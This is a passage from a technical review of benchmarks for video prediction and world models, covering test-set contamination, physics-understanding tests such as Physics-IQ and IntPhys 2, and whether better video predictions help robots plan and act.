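Neither suite tests models that started from a large video generator, so their rankings may not apply to such models. Researchers still score new models on the old datasets. In 2026, Tang and colleagues used KTH, Human3.6M, TaxiBJ and WeatherBench, and Li and colleagues used Cityscapes and KITTI. Some older results remain competitive. On KTH with a 20-frame horizon, Tang and colleagues' new model has a lower PSNR (26.98 dB) than PredRNN++ from 2018 (28.13 dB).

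Pretraining makes comparisons less equal. Li and colleagues started with the weights of Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator, and trained further on driving clips. On 256 Cityscapes test clips, their model has an FVD of 151.2, compared with 184.8 for MCVD, which was trained on Cityscapes alone. Their comparison lists each model's type of input and number of training stages but not how much video it was trained on. The better FVD could therefore come from the new design, the pretraining or both. Training the same design from random weights would help separate the two effects.

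The same paper also shows that the size of the test set can change a score. When Li and colleagues scored their model on the full Cityscapes test set instead of 256 clips, FVD fell from 151.2 to 77.0, while SSIM barely changed (0.633 and 0.626). FVD tends to be higher with fewer videos. Comparing the 151.2 with another model's full-test score of 107.3 would wrongly make this model look worse than the other. Li and colleagues also keep the best of ten predictions, while some of the results they list use the best of 100.

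Pretraining also raises the risk that a model has already seen the test clips. KITTI, Cityscapes and KTH have been public for years, and large training collections often include material from the internet. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) compared image features to find matches. It found that some images from every benchmark it studied also appeared in large pretraining datasets, and that some datasets shared images between their training and test portions.

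That study covers image benchmarks, so it does not show that any video generator trained on KITTI or Cityscapes test clips. But training on test clips could be a worse problem for video prediction, because a model that had memorised a clip could reproduce its ending without predicting anything. Developers could search their training videos for test clips in a similar way. Outsiders usually can't, so they would need to test the model on new recordings made after its training data was collected.

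## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned physics?

Accurate prediction does not by itself show that a model has learned physics. A model can predict familiar scenes well by copying what happened in similar training clips, without learning a rule that holds in new conditions. To tell the two apart, researchers need test scenes in which copying gives the wrong answer.

Suppose every training clip shows a ball rolling at a constant speed between 1 and 4 metres per second. If xₜ is the ball's position in frame t, the rule for constant speed is:

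xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁

A model that has learned this rule can predict a ball at any speed. A model that copies the most similar training clip can do just as well between 1 and 4 metres per second, but it will slow a ball moving at 6 metres per second to about 4. On an ordinary test set, such as Moving MNIST's, both models would get the same score.

### Simple motion inside and outside the training range

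Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment much like this one in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated clips of a ball moving at constant velocity, two balls colliding, or a ball flying in an arc. They gave the models the first three frames, had them generate the rest, and compared the balls' velocities in the generated frames with the simulator's. Their training sets ranged from 30,000 to 3 million clips, and their largest models had several hundred million parameters.

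For sizes and speeds within the training range, the errors were tiny and shrank with more data and larger models. Outside that range, they were about ten times as large, and neither more data nor larger models helped much. Models trained only on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball turn round. The models also seemed to match colour first, then size, speed and shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, for example, a model could turn a blue ball into a blue square.

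New combinations of familiar objects were easier to predict. When the number of combinations in the training data rose from 6 to 60, the share of generated videos that people judged physically wrong fell from 67% to 10%. Variety in the training data therefore helped much more here than quantity had helped with unfamiliar speeds.

### Physion: will the objects touch?

*Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a yes-or-no question instead of frame scores. It has eight kinds of simulated scene, in which objects fall, roll, collide or knock each other over. People and models see the start of a clip and predict whether a red object will touch a yellow one. Since the models don't output yes-or-no answers, Bear and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict contact from each model's internal features.

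People did far better than the video models, including SVG, the probabilistic model from the Moving MNIST experiments. Among the video models, those that represented each object separately generally did better. Networks that received the objects' true positions and shapes from the simulator did better still, and their answers were more like people's. Bear and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is getting a physical description of the scene from the pixels.

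These results predate today's large video generators. The classifier also makes a good score harder to interpret, because it trains on the same kinds of scenes and could pick up cues such as the initial distance between the two objects.

### Physics-IQ: filming real experiments

For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 real experiments with solids, fluids, light, heat and magnets. They filmed each one twice, from three angles. A model receives either up to three seconds of video or only its last frame, usually with a written description, and generates the next five seconds. Some experiments have an unusual setup, such as a row of dominoes interrupted by a rubber duck, where only the dominoes on one side of the duck should fall.

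To score a video, Motamed and colleagues mark the pixels that change between frames as moving. They then compare the real and generated movement in three ways, each based on intersection over union (IoU), the segmentation score from the driving tests:

- **Spatial IoU** measures where anything moved.
- **Spatiotemporal IoU** measures where and when it moved.
- **Weighted spatial IoU** measures where and how much it moved.

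The fourth score is mean squared error. The persistence baseline, which predicts a frozen picture, gets zero on the first three scores whenever something actually moved, so it is much weaker here than on Human3.6M.

Two real takes of the same experiment don't match exactly. Their average spatial IoU was only 0.678, so Motamed and colleagues scaled the scores to give a second real take 100. In early 2025, VideoPoet scored highest of the eight models they tested, with 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, with 10.0.

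They also tested visual realism by showing a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a real and a generated video and asking it to pick the generated one. It was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, barely better than guessing, and up to 86.9% for the other models. By this measure, Sora made the most realistic videos, but it had the worst physics score. Across the eight models, the correlation between realism and physics was −0.46, not statistically significant (p = 0.249).

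Motamed and colleagues describe physical understanding as "unrelated to visual realism", but eight models are too few to show this, since only a correlation stronger than about 0.7 in either direction would have been statistically significant. Sora's result shows that a realistic video can be physically wrong, although Sora also often cut to a new shot, which lowers the score whether or not the physics is right.

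### The latest Physics-IQ scores

Scores have risen quickly. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports 59.7 for NVIDIA's largest Cosmos 3 model when it continues a video, about twice VideoPoet's score. The score reaches 63.4 with WMReward, a method from *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026). WMReward generates several videos and keeps the one that best fits the predictions of V-JEPA 2, which predicts features instead of pixels. Unlike best-of-N scoring, it does not use the real outcome to choose.

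Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found faults in more than half of the benchmark's 198 test clips. Of the written descriptions, 69 were wrong or unclear, and 59 clips contained movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. They corrected both and changed the scoring so that every clip counts equally. For each clip, let v be a score comparing the generated video with the first real take, and r the same score comparing the second take with the first. The new score is:

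score = ¼ [min(1, r_MSE / v_MSE) + Σ min(1, v_IoU / r_IoU)]

The sum covers the three IoU scores. If a generated video has a spatial IoU of 0.3 and the second real take has 0.6, the spatial part of the score is one half.

*World Models Need a Physical Registry* (October 2026) has the most recent results. Its method, Physical Registry, gives a video generator a forecast of features from a V-JEPA-type network.

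| Model | Version of Physics-IQ | From one image | From video |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | Original | 20.3 | 29.5 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | Original | 43.8 | 59.7 |
| Cosmos 3 Super with WMReward | Original | 48.9 | 63.4 |
| Magi-1 | Verified | 30.2 | 48.4 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | Verified | 42.7 | 48.0 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | Verified | 37.3 | 46.5 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano with Physical Registry | Verified | 43.6 | 49.5 |
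| The same, choosing among ten candidates | Verified | 45.8 | 52.1 |

The two versions use different scoring, so their results are not directly comparable.

### How much of the score is physics?

Changing the written description can affect the score as much as changing the model. When Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to suit each model, Sora 2's score under the original scoring doubled from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because its camera moved less. Cosmos 3 Nano gained about 7 points on the Verified version when Claude Opus 5 expanded its descriptions, slightly more than it gained from Physical Registry. If an expanded description states what will happen next, the language model may have done some of the physical prediction.

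Together, the corrections changed the ranking of the six models that Rädsch and colleagues tested. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. A hosted model can also change while keeping its name. With the same descriptions and scoring, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025 but averaged 12.7 over four runs in April 2026.

A physically reasonable video can still lose points, because a single image may not show how fast a ball is moving and two real takes cannot show every possible outcome. Scores are much higher on WorldModelBench, which rates how well a video obeys physics without comparing it with a recording. Cosmos 3 Nano scores 4.50 out of 5 for physical adherence on that benchmark. Avoiding obvious violations of physics is evidently much easier than predicting the outcome of a particular experiment.

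### IntPhys 2: possible and impossible events

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell possible events from impossible ones. Its 1,416 simulated videos cover four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and do not pass through each other.

Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and the ball either rolls straight on or changes course. Rolling straight on is possible only when the path is clear, and changing course is possible only when the brick is there. A model can't succeed by always preferring one kind of motion, because each is right half the time.

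A video prediction model does not give a verdict, so Bordes and colleagues use its prediction error, which they call surprise. If f turns frames into features, p predicts the features of later frames and d measures distance, then:

surprise = d(p(f(earlier frames)), f(later frames))

In each pair, the impossible video should have the higher surprise. Language models such as Gemini instead classify a single video as plausible or implausible. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 50.

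| Model | What it predicts | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, held-out videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Features | 98.3 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Features | 87.2 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed image codes | 85.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | A yes-or-no answer | 56.4 | 56.1 |
| People | – | – | 92.4 |

V-JEPA 2's score of 56.4% is only weak evidence that it does better than chance. The 344 held-out videos make 172 pairs, and a model that guessed would score at least this high about one time in twenty. The low scores on IntPhys 2 may partly reflect limited memory, since objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests and the camera often moves, but people still do the test easily.

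The scores are from 2025, and newer models may do better. The answers to the held-out videos are private, so a model cannot have learned them from public data. Researchers can get a score only by submitting to Meta's *Leaderboard*.

### Choosing the true future

*Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests prediction with multiple-choice questions for language models that accept video. For each of 300 simulated clips of stacked blocks, the models see the first eight frames and choose the last eight from four options. The wrong options are the true ending in reverse, the opening frames in reverse, and a version with its middle frames shuffled.

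Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 69.6% of the time, and the other nine models scored between 17% and 42%. Guessing would score 25%. Ten people who tried some of the questions averaged 80%.

Choosing between sequences is easier than generating one, because the model only has to reject three wrong options rather than work out where every block will land. Here it could reject a sequence because blocks rise from the floor or jump about, without working out whether the tower was stable. A stronger test would include plausible wrong options, such as the tower falling the other way, but this one has none. Multiple choice does avoid Physics-IQ's problem of marking down a reasonable video because it differs from the recording.

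A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has a poor grasp of physics either. In another of Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, the models saw a whole video and had to find the frames just before or after a given action. Gemini scored 73.9% when the options were written descriptions but only 30.0% when they were frames, so comparing sets of frames is hard for it even when there is nothing to predict.

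### Is it better to predict features than pixels?

A model trained to predict pixels has to reproduce every leaf and shadow, though most of this detail has nothing to do with how objects move. A model that predicts features can ignore some of it. Supporters of feature prediction argue that this makes physics easier to learn. Their best evidence comes from the original IntPhys, where the feature predictor V-JEPA scored 98.3% and the pixel predictor VideoMAEv2 scored 59.4%. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) also reports that the larger of two V-JEPA models matched people at judging single videos from the private IntPhys test set.

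The advantage mostly disappears on harder tests. On IntPhys 2, V-JEPA 2 got five more of the 172 pairs right than VideoMAEv2. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) lists scores of only 59% to 60% for V-JEPA on InfLevel, another test of impossible events. Even on the original IntPhys, Cosmos-4B came close to V-JEPA 2, although it predicts codes designed for rebuilding the image.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, examined what V-JEPA 2's surprise responds to. They simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stopping at platform height or continuing to fall. Physically, the sphere should stop only when the platform is there.

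V-JEPA 2's average error, or surprise, was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. The error tracked the sphere's motion rather than whether the event was physically possible. When Hristov and colleagues set a fixed error threshold for calling a clip impossible, the classification was correct 80.7% of the time over the opening but only 27.1% over the platform. In a separate test on videos of colliding objects, repeating a single frame throughout a clip raised the average error, although a still scene breaks no physical law. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) likewise warns that accuracy based on average surprise is very sensitive to noise.

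A model's features may contain more information than its surprise score reveals. Hristov and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features from IntPhys 2 videos and tested them on new scenes. The classifiers identified impossible events 57.9% of the time with features from V-JEPA 2, which is still a low score, and 49.2% of the time with features from VideoMAE2, a pixel predictor. The difference was statistically reliable, but the two networks also differ in design and training data, so it may not come from predicting features instead of pixels.

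Video generators provide the most practical evidence for feature prediction. Physical Registry raised the Verified scores of all the Cosmos and Wan models tested, after training that excluded Physics-IQ videos. Some of the gain may come from the extra training. The paper's comparison with ordinary training on the same data used the model that gained least, 1.5 points. Physical Registry raised the larger Wan model's score from 32.2 to 38.4. Blanking out the forecast at test time lowered it to 35.9, so more than half of the gain remained.

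The same paper reports higher scores of 51.2 from an image and 55.1 from video, but those models had trained on centre-camera footage of the benchmark's own experiments. They were tested on side views of the same experiments, so their training data already included how each one ends.

The two ways of choosing between generated videos also seem to conflict, though both raise Physics-IQ scores. WMReward favours videos that V-JEPA 2 can predict well, while *World Models Need a Physical Registry* keeps the candidate that departs most from the feature forecast. A forecast made from a single image may show too little movement, in which case departing from it would help. Whatever the reason, a low feature prediction error can't simply mean that a video is physically correct.

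### Do failures show that the laws are missing?

Kang and colleagues conclude that their models generalise by imitating similar cases, and that scaling alone will not be enough for video generators to learn fundamental physical laws. Motamed and colleagues set out a related argument that a model trained only on video gets no data on the effects of its own actions, so it has difficulty distinguishing causes from coincidences.

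The argument against Kang and colleagues' broader conclusion is that their models were small and their data narrow. If all the balls in the training data move at 1 to 4 metres per second, the data are equally consistent with a law of constant velocity and a law that balls never exceed 4 metres per second. Large generators were trained on far more kinds of motion, and larger ones seem to do better. The three Cosmos 3 models, from smallest to largest, score 32.7, 37.3 and 42.7 on Physics-IQ Verified when generating video from an image.

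Those scores show better prediction, but they can't show whether the improvement comes from learning physical rules, because outsiders don't know which videos the models trained on. A larger model may have trained on more videos of falling dominoes, perhaps even some with an obstacle in the way. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, knew which motions their models had trained on. Their experiment is good evidence that small models trained on narrow data copy similar cases, but much weaker evidence about today's generators.

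The complaint about strict scoring applies more strongly to Physics-IQ than to the other tests. A badly worded description or a moving camera can greatly lower a model's Physics-IQ score, but neither can explain a wrong velocity in Kang and colleagues' simulations or a failure to recognise an impossible event in IntPhys 2.

Changing one condition and checking whether the prediction changes correctly would be more informative than another average score. The driving benchmark VehDyn does this for road friction and speed, and most models respond poorly. But *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 benchmarks for robots and world models and found that almost none measure whether a model can predict what would have happened under different conditions. Physics-IQ has suitable clips, including dominoes with and without the duck, and a pillow hit by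 either a kettlebell or a sheet of paper. However, it scores each clip separately, so a model that predicted the same dent in the pillow both times could still get partial credit.

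## Do better predictions make robots act better?

Better predictions can help a robot act, but the usual video scores are a poor guide to which model will help most. A robot can use a video prediction model in two main ways. It can predict the outcomes of many possible actions and choose the best action. Or the model can generate a video of a robot doing the task, and an inverse dynamics model then infers the actions that would produce that motion. In both cases, a closed-loop evaluation can measure how often the robot succeeds.

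### Planning with a video model

Researchers call the first approach visual foresight, or visual planning. The robot behind the BAIR data planned its pushes this way. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the latest camera frames and a goal image, such as a picture of a desk with its sliding door open.
2. Sample a few hundred sequences of actions at random.
3. Have the model predict the frames that would follow each sequence.
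4. Give each sequence a cost that grows with the difference between its predicted frames and the goal image.
5. Execute the first action of the best sequence, then start again with the new camera frames.

With f for the model, I for the context frames, G for the goal image and C for the cost, the planner looks for the actions a₁, …, a_T that minimise:

Σᵢ C(f(I, a₁, …, a_T)ᵢ, G)

The sum covers the predicted frames. Starting again after every action reduces the effect of prediction errors, because the robot sees what happened before it chooses its next action.

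The cost function can lead to a poor plan even when the predictions are right. A robot arm often covers more pixels than the object it is moving, so a plan that puts only the arm in the right place may look close to the goal image.

### VP2: one planner, many predictors

Tian, Finn and Wu (2023), in *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction*, built the VP2 benchmark around this procedure. It has 11 kinds of task and 310 task instances, each with its own starting state and goal image. In one simulated setting, a robot pushes objects across a table. In the other, it presses buttons, opens a slide or a drawer, and pushes blocks off a desk.

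VP2 fixes the planner, its objective and the training data, so researchers supply only a model that predicts ten frames from two context frames and a list of actions. On the table tasks, the planner minimises squared pixel error. On the desk tasks, its objective also includes the output of an image classifier trained to recognise success. Tian and colleagues tuned the planner using the simulator as a perfect predictor. The success rate with that predictor shows how much a better video model could improve the results.

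They trained three versions each of two probabilistic models, FitVid and a modified SVG. One version used squared error alone as the reconstruction loss, and the other two added LPIPS with a weight of 1 or 10.

| Model and loss | Open slide: FVD (lower is better) | Open slide: success | Push upright block off desk: FVD (lower is better) | Push upright block off desk: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
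| SVG, squared error | 22.5 | 58% | 18.3 | 47% |
| SVG, LPIPS weight 1 | 4.9 | 10% | 11.0 | 68% |
| SVG, LPIPS weight 10 | 22.6 | 10% | 18.9 | 20% |
| FitVid, squared error | 15.1 | 38% | 20.5 | 50% |
| FitVid, LPIPS weight 1 | 10.2 | 36% | 9.8 | 75% |
| FitVid, LPIPS weight 10 | 9.8 | 13% | 7.3 | 83% |

On the slide task, adding LPIPS with a weight of 1 improved SVG's FVD from 22.5 to 4.9, the best of the six, but success fell from 58% to 10%. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain so large a fall if each task has 30 instances, which assumes the desk instances are divided evenly among the seven desk tasks. On the block task, the same change improved both FVD and success, and the three versions with the lowest FVD had the highest success rates, in the same order.

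SSIM and LPIPS were no more reliable. On the slide task, both did get slightly worse when SVG's success rate collapsed, but they also ranked every version of FitVid above every version of SVG, even though SVG trained with squared error opened the slide most often. On a button-pressing task, FitVid's three versions had SSIMs from 0.973 to 0.975, while their success rates ranged from 32% to 82%.

### How a sharp prediction misleads a planner

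In one example from Tian and colleagues, a model predicts sharp frames of the slide moving by itself. Such a video can resemble real videos of the slide opening, so it may not raise FVD much. But if the model predicts that the slide will open whatever the robot does, the planner can't use those predictions to choose the actions that would actually open it.

Even rare prediction errors can lead a robot to choose a plan that fails. Suppose two of 200 candidate plans would open the slide, and the model correctly predicts both successes and 99% of the failures. It will also wrongly predict success for about two of the other 198 plans, so about half the plans that look successful will fail.

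A planner searches for the best predicted outcome, which leads it to choose actions whose results the model overestimates. Improving the model's average accuracy does not necessarily remove these errors. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a long-known problem in reinforcement learning, where machines learn to act in ways that earn rewards. They propose measuring the effect directly, as an "exploitability gap", and found that recent papers on generative world models rarely do so.

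A blurry prediction can sometimes be more useful to a planner than a sharp one. Suppose an action has a probability p of opening the slide, and D is the squared difference between pictures of the open and closed slide. A deterministic model trained on squared error will ideally predict a blend of the two pictures. The squared difference between the blend and the goal image is:

cost = (1 − p)² D

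The cost falls as p rises, so the planner still prefers the action most likely to work. A sharp sample from a probabilistic model shows the slide either open, at a cost of 0, or closed, at a cost of D. If one candidate plan has an 80% chance of opening the slide and each of the other 199 has a 5% chance, about ten of the poor plans will appear to succeed when the model draws one sample for each. A planner that picks randomly among the apparent successes will choose the good plan only about 8% of the time, even though the model's probabilities are correct. Averaging many samples for each plan would solve this but take much more computation.

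Tian and colleagues' experiment does not show which of these problems caused SVG's failure on the slide task. To counter overconfident predictions, they tried running four models and penalising plans on which the models disagreed. Success improved slightly on the upright-block task, stayed about the same on a button task and fell slightly on the slide task.

Larger models and more training data did not help much either. On the table tasks, performance did not clearly improve as models grew from about 6 million to 300 million parameters. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 sequences helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off. Tian and colleagues suggest that the scripted training data contained too narrow a range of actions.

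Prediction speed also matters. The diffusion model MCVD was competitive at planning, but it took 220 seconds on one graphics processor to predict the outcomes of 200 candidate plans, which is too slow for a robot that replans after every action. The full-sized FitVid took 5.6 seconds.

### Choosing among a policy's proposals

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing policy, a program that chooses actions, to propose several plans, rather than random sampling, which is slow to find good actions. A video model predicts the outcome of each plan, and a scoring step selects one. The agent acts on that plan, observes the result and repeats the process.

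The benchmark covers four simulated tasks: recognising a partly hidden object, finding the place shown in a photograph, answering questions about a building, and moving objects with a robot arm. The table gives success rates for three of them. The best video model differs between rows.

| Task | Policy | Policy alone | With the best video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | Vision-language model | 50.3% | 64.8% |
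| Finding a place | Vision-language model | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Moving objects | Vision-language model | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| Moving objects | Diffusion policy | 24.0% | 44.7% |

On the first two tasks, every video model improved on the vision-language policy alone. On the robot arm task, the same policy gained at most 2 percentage points, or four more successes in 200 attempts, which could easily be chance. The five video models without further training on robot data did not help, with success rates of 44.0% to 44.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact and the movement of a robot arm are much harder to predict than a change of view.

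The diffusion policy gained far more, but with a video model it only matched the vision-language policy without one. Some of its gain may come from the scoring step. Scoring the same proposals without predicted video would show how much the predictions contributed.

Zhang and colleagues also raised the success rate with one video model from 53.4% to 61.0% by increasing the average number of predictions in each recognition episode from 3 to 11. A fair comparison of two video models therefore requires the same number of predictions from each.

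### WorldArena: three uses for one model

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, published in February 2026, tested 14 models on two-armed tasks from RoboTwin 2.0. They scored open-loop video with 16 measures, including sharpness, smoothness of motion, depth and whether the video follows the instruction. The average of these is the overall video score. They also tested some of the models in three roles:

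- **Making training data.** The model generates videos of a task, and an inverse dynamics model adds the actions. A robot policy called π0.5 then trains on 25 of these examples.
- **Evaluating policies.** A policy acts inside the model's generated video, and its success rate there is compared with its success rate in the simulator.
- **Planning.** The model generates a video from the first frame and an instruction. The simulator then executes the actions that an inverse dynamics model recovers from it.

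The overall video score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with usefulness for generating data, and 0.360 with planning success. Shang and colleagues conclude that greater visual realism does not bring proportional gains in robot tasks.

The last two correlations are very uncertain because they come from only six models and two tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell. The table shows each model's average over the 16 video measures and its success rate on each task.

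| Model | Video score | Policy trained on its data: bottle, bell | Planning: bottle, bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie Envisioner | 43.6 | 7%, 21% | 10%, 20% |
| Vidar | 51.6 | 13%, 53% | 2%, 19% |
| RoboMaster | 51.8 | 7%, 68% | 8%, 20% |
| TesserAct | 53.2 | 1%, 35% | 1%, 35% |
| Wan 2.2 | 54.5 | 15%, 41% | 12%, 20% |
| WoW | 54.9 | 45%, 71% | 20%, 21% |

These numbers reproduce the published correlations of 0.600 with data usefulness and 0.360 with planning. With six models, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.4 to 0.95 and from −0.6 to 0.9. Leaving out Genie Envisioner, whose video score is far below the others, reverses the order of the two correlations, with data usefulness falling to 0.32 and planning rising to 0.83. TesserAct's results are identical in both roles, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

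The six models planned poorly. None succeeded more than 20% of the time on the bottle task or 35% on the bell task. A π0.5 policy, which maps observations directly to actions and was trained on real data, succeeded 77% of the time with the bottle and 66% with the bell. Five of the six models scored between 19% and 21% on the bell task, so that task hardly distinguishes between them.

The data results are more encouraging. On the bell task, policies trained on videos from RoboMaster and WoW scored 68% and 71%, slightly above the 66% for policies trained on real data. Each rate comes from 100 attempts, so differences this small could be chance. On the bottle task, even policies trained on WoW's videos scored only 45%, compared with 77% for real data.

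To test whether world models can evaluate policies, Shang and colleagues trained five versions of π0.5 with different levels of skill. The policies' success rates in the simulator correlated strongly with those in the world model CtrlWorld, and less strongly with those in Cosmos-Predict 2.5. Both world models made the policies look more successful than they were, perhaps because the models had learned too much from successful examples. A consistent overestimate may still rank policies correctly, but it is dangerous when someone has to decide whether a policy is good enough to use.

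### Turning generated video into actions

*RoboWM-Bench* (April 2026) also tests whether a robot can carry out what a generated video shows. A model receives a starting image and a task description, then generates a video of either a human hand or a robot arm. For hand videos, software tracks the fingers and converts their positions into gripper movements. For robot videos, an inverse dynamics model estimates how the joints moved between consecutive frames. A simulator then executes the actions, with ten starting arrangements for each task.

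Wan 2.6, the strongest model overall, did much better with hands than with robot arms.

| Task | Human-hand video | Robot video |
|---|---|---|
| Push a button | 100% | 40% |
| Put an object on a plate | 70% | 20% |
| Put an object in a drawer | 80% | 0% |

The training data for video generators probably contains far more human hands than robot arms. Training Cosmos further on only 50 robot examples per task raised its success rate from 10% to 50% at picking up an object, and from 0% to 20% at putting an object in a drawer.

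Some of the failed videos looked convincing. In one, the fingers touch an object without gripping it, yet the object rises with the hand. In others, the robot arm changes shape slightly, so its gripper seems to reach the target, but a real arm with the same joint angles would put its gripper somewhere else. The same generated videos scored close to the maximum on PAI-Bench, which tests whether videos look plausible.

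WoW-World-Eval, the benchmark in *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test*, takes the actions recovered from generated videos and runs them on a real robot in nine tasks. Its overall video score correlates with human ratings at 0.93. But Hailuo, the model with the highest video score (52.6 out of 100), succeeded in only 2.5% of attempts. WoW-wan had the highest success rate, 40.7%, with a lower video score of 47.7. Three of the eight models never succeeded.

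The paper reports that success on the robot correlates with the video score, but the correlation is only about 0.37 across the eight models with both results, which is too weak to be convincing with so few models. WoW-wan's lead over Hailuo is too large to be chance, but the same group developed WoW-wan, the benchmark and the inverse dynamics model, and took the nine tasks from its own data. Familiarity with the robot and its surroundings may explain part of the lead.

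### Is the predictor or the inverse dynamics model at fault?

An attempt can fail even when the video is correct, because the inverse dynamics model may infer the wrong actions from it. Such a model can also get a car's path wrong in a driving test.

*RoboWM-Bench* tests for this with real videos of successful robot tasks. When the simulated robot executed actions recovered from these videos, it succeeded 95.7% of the time. With an earlier version of the inverse dynamics model, trained without simulated data, it succeeded only 71.4% of the time. Changing the inverse dynamics model therefore made a difference of 24 percentage points on the same videos, which is more than the gap between many of the video models. The simulator itself seems to cause few errors. Replaying the original robot commands from 70 successes and 70 failures produced the same outcome as on the real robot every time.

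The 95.7% may still be too high for generated video. A generated arm can have blurred fingers or a slightly wrong shape, and an inverse dynamics model trained on real and simulated arms may handle these badly. In WoW-World-Eval, the inverse dynamics model was trained only on real recordings, so a general video generator such as Hailuo could fail partly because its robots look different from those in the recordings. To check this, people could pick out generated videos that show a task done correctly, and testers could measure how often the robot succeeds with them.

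An inverse dynamics model can also hide a prediction error. It recovers the arm's motion from the generated video, and the simulator or the real world then determines what happens to the object. If the video shows the correct arm movement but the cup vanishes halfway through, the robot may still pick up the real cup. These tests therefore mainly measure whether the video model can show a suitable movement. VP2 and World-in-World start with known actions, so they need no inverse dynamics model, and their results depend much more on how well the video model predicts the effects of those actions.

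The result also depends on the planner, so starting with known actions does not completely isolate the predictor. On VP2's table tasks, SVG succeeded 80% of the time with the standard planner. In early tests with two other planners, it succeeded 87% and 48% of the time.

### How many benchmarks compare prediction with direct control?

Jena and colleagues surveyed 160 benchmarks and counted 113 that run a policy and measure its success, 43 that score predictions without acting on them, and only four that turn predictions into executed actions. Those four are WorldSimBench, World-in-World, RoboWM-Bench and WorldArena. The survey leaves out VP2 and WoW-World-Eval, which also fit its definition of this last group, so the true number is at least six.

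The survey also counts 11 benchmarks that directly compare world models with policies that map observations straight to actions. Its definition requires such a benchmark to run both kinds of policy under the same protocol. But the survey's more detailed table names seven of the 11 and classes five of those as open-loop tests, including CoPhy, a 2019 test of physical reasoning. Open-loop tests do not run a robot policy, so the number of real comparisons is probably well below 11.

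Jena and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks can't show whether world models make better robots. This seems right in general, although World-in-World shows that video models can help with particular tasks. A fair comparison would give a system that predicts video and one that doesn't the same training data and similar computing power, then report the difference for each kind of task. WorldArena's comparison of video planners with π0.5 does not do this, because the systems differ in much more than whether they predict video.

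### The case for keeping open-loop scores

Some users need only a prediction. A weather forecaster wants to know where rain will fall, and the forecast does not change the weather. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that a weather emulator can be a capable world model without any planner. Yu and colleagues likewise accept video quality as a main target when the purpose is to generate video, but they object to using it as evidence that a model will help a robot make decisions.

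Open-loop scores also help find the cause of a failure. *Agentic World Modeling* notes that closed-loop success depends on exploration, search and the choice of reward as well as the model's predictions. If a robot fails, testing the predicted frames separately can show whether the video model needs work.

Prediction scores usually take less work to obtain than measures of robot performance, and they can be more precise. A tester can score thousands of recorded clips without operating a robot. RoboWM-Bench has ten attempts for each task, so one extra success changes the result by 10 percentage points. Tian and colleagues say that VP2 may take too much computation to run regularly during training, and they expect researchers to use it alongside other scores.

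Some open-loop scores track a robot's success. On World-in-World's recognition task, Zhang and colleagues used one minus LPIPS to score how closely each model's predicted views matched what the agent actually saw. Models with higher scores tended to help the agent more, whereas a score for attractive, high-quality images was a poor guide to success. LPIPS was less useful on VP2's slide task, where FitVid scored better but SVG had the higher success rate.

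A better open-loop test for planning would run different actions from the same starting state in a simulator. Testers could then check, without a planner or an inverse dynamics model, whether the model predicts where the object ends up after each action and ranks the actions correctly.
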